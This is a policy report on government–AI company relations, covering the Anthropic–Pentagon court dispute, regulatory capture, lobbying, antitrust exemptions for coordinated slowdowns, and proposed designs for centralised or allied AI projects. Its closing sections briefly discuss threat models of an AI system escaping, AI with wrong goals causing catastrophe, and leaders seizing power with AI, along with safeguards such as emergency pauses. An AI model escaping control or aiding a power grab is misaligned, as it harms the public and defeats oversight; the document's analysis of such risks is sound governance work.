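For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop its contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can buy Claude and military contractors can use it for their other work. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord alongside the president, who had earlier banned the company. Michael, whose memo called Anthropic hostile, is now designing the system that developers are supposed to use to report AI incidents to the government.

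Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers practically every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Whatever the court decides, the losing side could then appeal to the Supreme Court.

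### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold vital technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it intends no harm.

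People who like Anthropic's limits might object to a different company's. For example, a chief executive who opposed defending Taiwan could train his company's model to refuse any task that might help, and voters didn't elect him and couldn't remove him. He might also keep the restriction quiet. The government's lawyers raised a similar possibility when they warned that Anthropic could secretly train its moral judgements into Claude. An officer under missile attack shouldn't have to call a developer for permission, but Michael says Anthropic told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that they would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits.

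A company that declines to sell something has not vetoed it, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor or build its own system. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. A refusal would be much closer to a veto if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, or if the military depended on it so heavily that switching would take years. That would be a good reason for the Pentagon to use several suppliers and test replacements in advance, but a weaker reason to call the company a security threat.

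"All lawful uses" is also a less democratic standard than it sounds. If Amodei is right about surveillance law, some uses may be legal only because legislators never considered them. The executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret. Hegseth was asking Anthropic to trust that judgement rather than obey a decision by Congress about AI.

Anthropic's refusal at least brought the question of limits on government use into the open. Its supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacity. But one company's contract is a poor substitute for a law. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and Anthropic could drop its limits next year if its management changed or it badly needed money.

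The limits are also narrower than the public argument might suggest. In June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said such use would not have broken the company's rules. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent a human from approving a strike that turns out to be a terrible mistake. And a supplier that can't see how its customer uses the product will struggle to notice a breach of contract.

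The two sides agree on more than their language implies. Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, and the government's lawyers did not claim in court that every company must sell to the Pentagon. They disagree mainly about what consequences a company may face for refusing. It is fair for the company to lose the contract, but unfair for the government to tell unrelated customers to stay away, since few companies could then risk refusing anything.

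### What the courts did not decide

Neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon or an intelligence agency may use AI without a warrant to analyse personal data it has bought from brokers. Anthropic's case was about whether a supplier could refuse to help, so the judges did not need to decide whether the surveillance itself would be constitutional.

The courts also left open when the military may let AI choose and attack targets. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. The rulings don't establish whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough for this use.

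Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has decided whether it could force a developer to supply a model without safeguards or train a new one. Courts might treat an order to deliver an existing product very differently from an order to retrain it. Until a government tries, companies negotiating with the Pentagon will have to guess how much they could refuse in an emergency.

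## Does cooperation favour the largest AI companies?

Cooperation between governments and AI companies probably favours the largest companies, though deliberate rule-rigging plays a smaller part than critics often suggest. A large company can spread the cost of security over far more revenue, and it has the staff and contacts to influence policy while officials are still writing it. But there is little direct evidence that security rules have driven smaller developers out of the market. Most American rules so far are voluntary or apply only to the biggest developers, and the cost of computing power probably keeps out many more newcomers than the cost of security does.

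### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy shifts towards the interests of the industry it is supposed to govern. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in 1971. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express article about Amodei's call for slower AI development, cites his argument that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. A taxi company, for example, might ask a city to limit the number of licences, supposedly to protect passengers, and then charge more because it has fewer competitors.

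Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. For example, an official who wants to write a sensible rule about protecting model weights has to ask people who protect them, and most of those people work for companies that the rule would cover.

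Capture can also lead to too little regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals.

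Seventeen interviews can show how informed people think influence works, but not how often it succeeds, because the researchers did not follow a company's request through to a finished rule. Research on other industries has come closer to measuring success. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. It found that agencies tended to move their final rules towards what businesses wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. The law does not require public comments on a voluntary agreement like the White House accord, so it is harder to find out who asked for what.

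### When security costs everyone the same

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict security costs every frontier developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on security, while one with $100 million would spend half.

| Yearly revenue | Security at $50 million a year | Security at $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 200% |
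| $500 million | 10% | 40% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The higher figure is plausible. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A smaller company might pay less, because Anthropic chose to spend that much and has more models and employees to evaluate. But Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators at every frontier developer, and a start-up could struggle to pay even a tenth of Anthropic's bill.

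A company that already meets a standard loses little when the government imposes it on everyone, while its competitors have to catch up. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Amodei's proposal to Bruce Yandle's story of the "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought in customers. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei plays both roles.

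The table exaggerates the effect of regulation, though, because companies would pay for some of this security anyway. If the smallest company would have spent $30 million to keep out criminals, a rule requiring $50 million costs it an extra $20 million, or 20 percent of its revenue. Officials can reduce this extra cost by giving every developer free warnings and security tools. A small company can also rent space in a well-guarded data centre instead of building one, but it may have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell competing models.

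Security is also a fairly small part of the cost of training the most capable models. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) puts the industry's capital spending at about $450 billion in 2025 and between $700 billion and $870 billion in 2026. If a start-up spends $1 billion a year on computing power, paying $50 million for security would add only 5 percent to that cost. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) trace the concentration of the AI market to the structure of the technology, so the market would probably be concentrated even if governments and AI companies did not cooperate.

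Lawmakers can also spare small companies the strictest rules. California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must report on their safety standards and on incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should create fewer hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare.

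A revenue threshold can hurt companies that are about to cross it. If a law imposed the full $50 million cost at $500 million of revenue, a growing company would suddenly lose a tenth of its revenue. SB 53 costs far less because it mostly requires disclosure. Revenue can also be a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and no customers counts as small, however capable its model is.

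### Early knowledge and contracts

Companies that test their models with CAISI learn what the evaluators look for, and can prepare for rules based on the same tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may gain even more influence through the self-regulatory body they are planning, because newer start-ups could end up following standards written by these three competitors.

Some investors suspect that officials prefer an industry with few companies. According to PJ Media, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says Biden officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and advised him not to fund AI start-ups. Andreessen's firm invests in such start-ups, so he had a strong interest in opposing the policy he describes. His account is weak evidence of what officials decided, though it is a reason to ask for their records.

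The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that government interest in catastrophic AI risks brought officials and companies closer, but that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary. If so, large companies gained access to officials and accepted few duties in return.

Access to government has not always protected the largest AI companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company temporarily disabled both. Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that information from Amazon about supposed security flaws influenced the decision. Anthropic thought the concerns were exaggerated. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors but also sells its own AI models, so officials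 who rely on one company's warning about another need to check it independently.

Government contracts matter less for the money than for the security clearances and experience of classified systems that companies gain from them, which a newcomer can't acquire quickly. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for example, was worth at most $100 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of $50 billion, but it would double the revenue of the smallest company in the table.

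All four of the Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers went to large or heavily funded companies, including OpenAI, which soon replaced Anthropic. But the award values are upper limits on what the Pentagon will pay, and they don't show what share of its AI spending reaches smaller suppliers.

### Lobbyists and former officials

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI spent $1 million. Together they spent less than Google ($2.9 million), Amazon ($4.4 million) or Meta ($7.1 million) did alone. These companies lobby about many things besides AI security, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The figures show which companies can afford to lobby most, but not whether they got the policies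 they wanted.

The companies have also hired many former officials. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, published a list of former Biden officials in the AI industry in August 2026. The September update, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), lists more than 100 senior officials who joined the industry, 22 of them at OpenAI. The group does not want the next Democratic administration to give these people senior jobs, and its list leaves out Republicans.

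AI companies hire from both parties. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, now leads OpenAI's government outreach (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks*). OpenAI also hired Dean Ball, who helped publish Trump's AI Action Plan. Exame reports that Ball's new team will help OpenAI's leaders shape policy on frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in Obama's White House, co-led a study that informed SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed. He later became Anthropic's global affairs chief.

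These career moves don't prove that anyone favoured a future employer. Governments need technical experts, and many of those experts will have worked in the industry or want to. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). Still, officials who hope to work for a company have a reason not to annoy it. Better evidence would come from comparing the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who didn't.

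### Restrictions on open-weight models

An open-weight developer would be unable to follow some security rules, because it can't take back a model it has published. A law requiring developers to guard the weights of every powerful model would therefore ban open releases of those models. The Hoover Institution proposes a milder rule, under which developers would hold back weights until independent experts have tested the model, but testing takes time and money that a small developer may not have.

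Such restrictions could be very profitable for companies that keep their weights secret. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the coffee-shop experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about four times as much as Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. If the law took Kimi K3 off the American market, some of its users would have to buy the more expensive product.

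The losers would include a large company, Meta, which also releases open-weight models and spends more on lobbying than any other company in the Axios figures. Start-ups that build products on someone else's open model would probably suffer most, because they can't train a replacement and would have to buy access from companies that might launch a competing product.

US policy has so far favoured open models. In 2024 Biden's Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, and Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged their release. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Any harm to open-weight developers would therefore come mostly from future rules. A lawmaker who proposes such a rule should have to show that it would prevent attacks, given how quickly similar models appear in China.

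### Fearmongering or deregulation?

Critics accuse AI companies both of seeking too much regulation and of seeking too little. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" that was damaging AI start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about the dangers of unpredictable AI.

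Sacks made a fuller case in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly and can slow down whenever they like. He adds that they have a commercial reason to do so, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He concludes that if they insist on new regulation first, their appeal is "just another bid for regulatory capture".

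He also questions the independence of METR, a research organisation that Amodei has suggested as an embedded evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These connections would matter if a competitor needed METR's approval to train a model, though they don't make METR's findings wrong.

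Sacks's argument is strongest against rules that also cover companies behind the frontier. If Anthropic and OpenAI really are a duopoly, a rule for frontier developers alone would restrict only them, and their competitors could catch up. His advice to slow down voluntarily also ignores what happens if one company pauses and the other doesn't.

Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some burdens voluntarily. It committed to embedded evaluators before any law required them. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This is some evidence that he is sincere, though a reputation for caution may also attract business customers.

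The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes almost the opposite accusation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says companies and politicians use national security as a reason to abandon safety rules, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It depends on three assumptions that he rejects:

1. A country that moves faster will keep its lead for long enough to benefit.
2. Regulation seriously slows innovation.
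3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Abiri has good evidence that companies talk this way. In March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would decide a global competition. OpenAI also proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The freeze never became law.

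His evidence against the three assumptions is more mixed. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, but a small gap can still mean a lead of many months. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, so it may not apply well to software.

Sacks and Abiri could both be right, even about the same company. A developer gains from a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the developer, and loses from one that mainly limits its own products. It might sincerely support making tests it already runs compulsory, but lobby against a law that would make it pay for damage caused by its AI agents.

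California's SB 1047 is a good test of the capture theory. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small developers were exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If safety rules mainly benefited incumbents, three of the largest would have had little reason to object. Anthropic was more favourable after the bill's sponsor amended it, which fits both Sacks's suspicions and the company's own account of its beliefs.

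Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but that large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. He wrote the paper before he joined the White House or OpenAI. Officials can't know executives' motives, but they can work out what a proposed rule would cost a newcomer and whether the danger justifies that cost.

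### Can competitors agree to slow down?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", possibly including waivers of competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that companies might agree on safety checks that a model must pass before development continues, or limit the computing power they use for training. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as narrow.

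The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow AI development could look like a limit on output.

A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree on release dates. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the Court rejected that defence. An AI company would face less legal risk if it shared research on preventing cyberattacks but set its own release dates.

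The risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and tells other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement that could be prosecuted, but a binding promise to pause is much riskier.

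Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who oversees that division now, promised a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these comments and reports that the department is considering new guidance.

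Some smaller technology companies fear that an antitrust exemption for AI safety talks would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and suggest ways to hold the talks without one. Miller, a competition lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

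The strongest reply is that legal uncertainty can discourage even useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers may avoid joint safety testing for fear of an investigation. That fear has some basis, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress. Guidance from the Justice Department would not stop private lawsuits like this one, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

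Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on its design. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 and a smaller rival's scores 80. An agreement to stop at 110 would let the rival catch up, while an agreement to improve by no more than ten points a year would keep it 20 points behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Amodei's November proposals include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, so regulators would need to check how it affected companies that started later.

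The argument continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection. European officials are also wary. A Law360 headline reads, "EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk."

### Supervised agreements under section 708

US law already has a way for competitors to cooperate under supervision. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from competition law when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains the process:

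1. The president authorises the effort, and a department sponsors it.
2. The sponsor consults industry and other interests. It announces meetings in advance and holds them in public, unless national defence or confidentiality requires otherwise.
3. The attorney general consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The agreement can take effect only if the attorney general finds that it is necessary for a defence objective and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably work.
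4. The government normally publishes the agreement.
5. The attorney general reports to Congress and the president each year on its effects.

Companies lose the protection if they go beyond the agreement or deliberately violate competition law. The Trump administration has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and, since June 2026, for munitions, where it lets manufacturers share information about supply-chain shortages. Much of the rest of the Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless extended again, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), but section 708 has no expiry date.

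An agreement to share information about foreign attempts to steal model weights would fit this law well. It would have an obvious defence purpose, and the companies could still compete on prices and products. A coordinated slowdown would be much harder to justify, because the attorney general would have to find that slower AI development was necessary for national defence while the president argues that the country must stay ahead of China.

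Section 708 is better for competition than a general exemption, because someone outside the companies has to approve the terms. But this supervision may be weaker than it looks, since Mondaq found no reports of an attorney general rejecting a proposed agreement and no published court decisions on the limits of the protection. If officials closed the meetings for national security reasons, small developers might have no chance to object until the largest companies had agreed on the terms.

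## How closely should governments and AI companies be joined?

For now, governments should probably leave advanced AI with several private developers and require them to follow security rules. Merging the developers into one project would end the race between American companies and might make model weights harder to steal. But nobody has yet designed convincing limits on the people who would run such a project. The arguments are close, and a disastrous theft, or proof that officials can't enforce security rules, could reasonably change the answer.

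Five designs cover most of what researchers have proposed. Each has to protect model weights, avoid speeding up the AI race, keep some check on the people in charge and leave room for competitors, but none does well at all four.

### Separate companies under security rules

The loosest design leaves development to private companies but replaces today's voluntary arrangements with law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the rules could become stricter in stages. Companies would start by telling the government about very large training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. They would also have to meet security standards, and intelligence agencies would help them meet the highest ones.

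Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. A company that refused to follow the rules could lose access to advanced chips.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also describes this approach as promising, and suggests that companies might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The design's main weakness is that it depends on good regulation, because the companies would keep racing wherever the rules let them.

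### Utility rules and a public developer

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, want the government to build AI as well as regulate it. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, proposes publicly owned data centres, cloud services and models alongside private ones. The government would hire its own AI experts instead of relying on contractors, and those experts could also judge more accurately what private companies were trying to sell it.

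The other half of the proposal would regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. Utility rules typically require electricity and telephone companies to serve customers on fair terms. Applied to AI, they might stop a cloud provider from charging a start-up more because the start-up competes with the provider's own models.

The weakest point in the case for a public developer is whether it could keep up. The existing federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power is small, and Sitaraman and Pascal complain that it isn't truly public. A serious public developer would need billions of dollars a year and engineers who can earn far more elsewhere. A public developer would also give the executive a model that no outside supplier could withhold. In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, only government employees would be able to object.

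### A centralised American project

Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the companies joining the project more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and its large defence contractors, while the core researchers move to a secure site. He doesn't think a start-up can be trusted with superintelligence, and he has more faith in the existing checks on the American government than in a company's board.

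In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might attempt this without buying the companies. The government could use the Defense Production Act to take most of the advanced chips, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do so without Congress or the courts.

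The weakest point is obvious: the president would control the only frontier AI in the country, and perhaps in the world.

### An allied partnership

Belfield would prefer that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies, at heavily guarded sites. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would inspect each country's regulation, and countries that failed inspection couldn't import advanced chips.

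Such a system is possible because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have six to 59 manufacturers each. He acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if developers learned to build powerful models with far less computing power.

He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single country. It would at least give some foreign governments a say. But the United States would supply most of the chips and money, so its partners might have little power to stop a president who ignored them.

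### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI but no frontier developer to match America's or China's. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. They argue that without such a partnership, these countries must either depend on foreign AI, which its owners could restrict or cut off, or do without it and fall behind. The partners would share computing power, researchers and data, much as European countries built Airbus together.

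The partnership's main weakness is how little computing power it starts with. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion by 2028. The European Union has committed about that much, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions a year.

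They reply that talent and clever methods can partly make up for less money, and that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago and may not want to return. The partners would also have to agree on who controls the model, who can use it in a war and which country gets the data centres. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also explores a joint project between governments, but most of it is unfinished, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue that line of research.

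| Design | Security of weights | Effect on the race | Checks on those in charge | Room for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under security rules | Several targets; depends on enforcement | Companies still race unless rules restrain them | Government and companies can check each other | Good, if rules suit small companies |
| Utility rules and a public developer | One more target to guard | Probably little change | The state gains its own AI, but private AI remains | Good, if the rules work |
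| Centralised US project | Best defences, but the most attractive target | Ends the domestic race; may speed up China | Very weak | None at the frontier |
| Allied partnership | Strong defences, but spies have more countries to enter | Ends racing between partners; may speed up China | Allies can object, but may not be able to stop the US | Little or none at the frontier |
| Project without the US or China | Hard to guard without American help | Adds another contender | Several governments share control | More choice of supplier worldwide |

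### One Western project or several?

Forethought looked in detail at whether Western countries should combine their AGI projects into one. Its very tentative view is that this would "probably" do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. It also warns that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

The strongest reason to centralise AI development is that a single project would have no Western competitor pushing it to neglect safety. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, since regulation could restrain competing companies, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's products, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell models that customers can trust.

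A project with all the West's chips might also build a longer lead over China and then use some of that time for testing. But China could respond by combining its own companies, working faster or trying to slow the Americans down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the project too. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

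The arguments about power more clearly favor competing companies over a single project. Competing companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a reason to sell their best models to the public. A single project would have no rivals to expose it and little commercial pressure to share what it built. Officials could order it to let companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but they could later reverse that policy, whereas a company facing competitors has to sell its products to survive.

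Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. Good security might be possible for one project but not for several, or governments might fail to regulate competing companies. The danger of losing control of AI might also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Forethought's authors put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project, if having only one made that catastrophe much less likely.

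Forethought disputes the view that the debate is pointless because rising training costs make centralisation inevitable. It argues that higher costs could reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for instance, two projects could share the revenue and both make money.

### How many targets for thieves?

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that every project has a 10 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and that a theft from one project doesn't affect the chance of a theft from another.

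1. A single project has a 10 percent chance of a theft.
2. Four projects all escape theft with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 34 percent.
3. Now suppose the spies who would have attacked four projects all attack the single one. If each of their four attempts has a separate 10 percent chance of success, the single project's risk is also 34 percent.
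4. If security rules cut the risk at each of four projects to 2.5 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls to just under 10 percent.

A single project is safer in this example only if it has better defences or attracts less than four times as much effort from spies. It would probably have better defences, since government experts could concentrate on one organisation. But it might employ as many people in as many buildings as the four companies combined, so spies would have nearly as many ways in.

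Real thefts wouldn't be independent. If all four companies rented servers from the same cloud provider, one flaw could expose them all. The chance of at least one theft in a year would then be lower than 34 percent, but a bad year could bring several thefts at once. Over a longer period, the level of security also matters more than the number of projects. Even the single project, with a 10 percent risk each year, has a 41 percent chance of at least one theft within five years.

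The same arithmetic applies to abuse of power, with a different result. If the leaders of each project had a 5 percent chance of trying to seize power with its AI, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 19 percent with four projects and 5 percent with one. But with four projects, anyone who tried would face three others with similar technology, while whoever controlled a single project would face no such rival.

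### Could safeguards make one project safe?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts, to reduce the danger if the government centralises AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should.

1. Staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever the project used much more computing power, and whenever a model reached a listed ability. They would also have a protected way to dissent.
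2. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and work would stop at set points until the project had shown that it was safe to continue.
3. A board of technical experts would have legal power from Congress to block important decisions.
4. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division would follow foreign progress and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
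6. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
7. The board would limit how far AI could take over the project's own research.

For emergency reports, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used for urgent warnings since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time it took to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

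These measures would help most if the leaders wanted to be careful but lacked information, and much less if the leaders were the danger. A fast warning to the White House is useful when an AI system escapes, but not when the president has ordered something illegal. The board could refuse such an order if Congress had given it real authority and the president couldn't replace its members. But Forethought says it has seen no plan that is nearly strong enough to make a project obey its own checks once it had enormous power.

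### Lessons from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a centralised AI project, but its security was worse than its reputation suggests. The US Army ran it from 1942 in such secrecy that voters, most of Congress and even Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know what it was building. The physicist Klaus Fuchs nevertheless passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

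The Manhattan Project's move to civilian control is more encouraging. In 1945 many of the project's scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 instead, and a commission of five civilians took over in January 1947. The president chose the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a special committee of Congress supervised them. So a democracy can take a powerful technology away from its army, at least in peacetime and when the scientists are willing to speak up.

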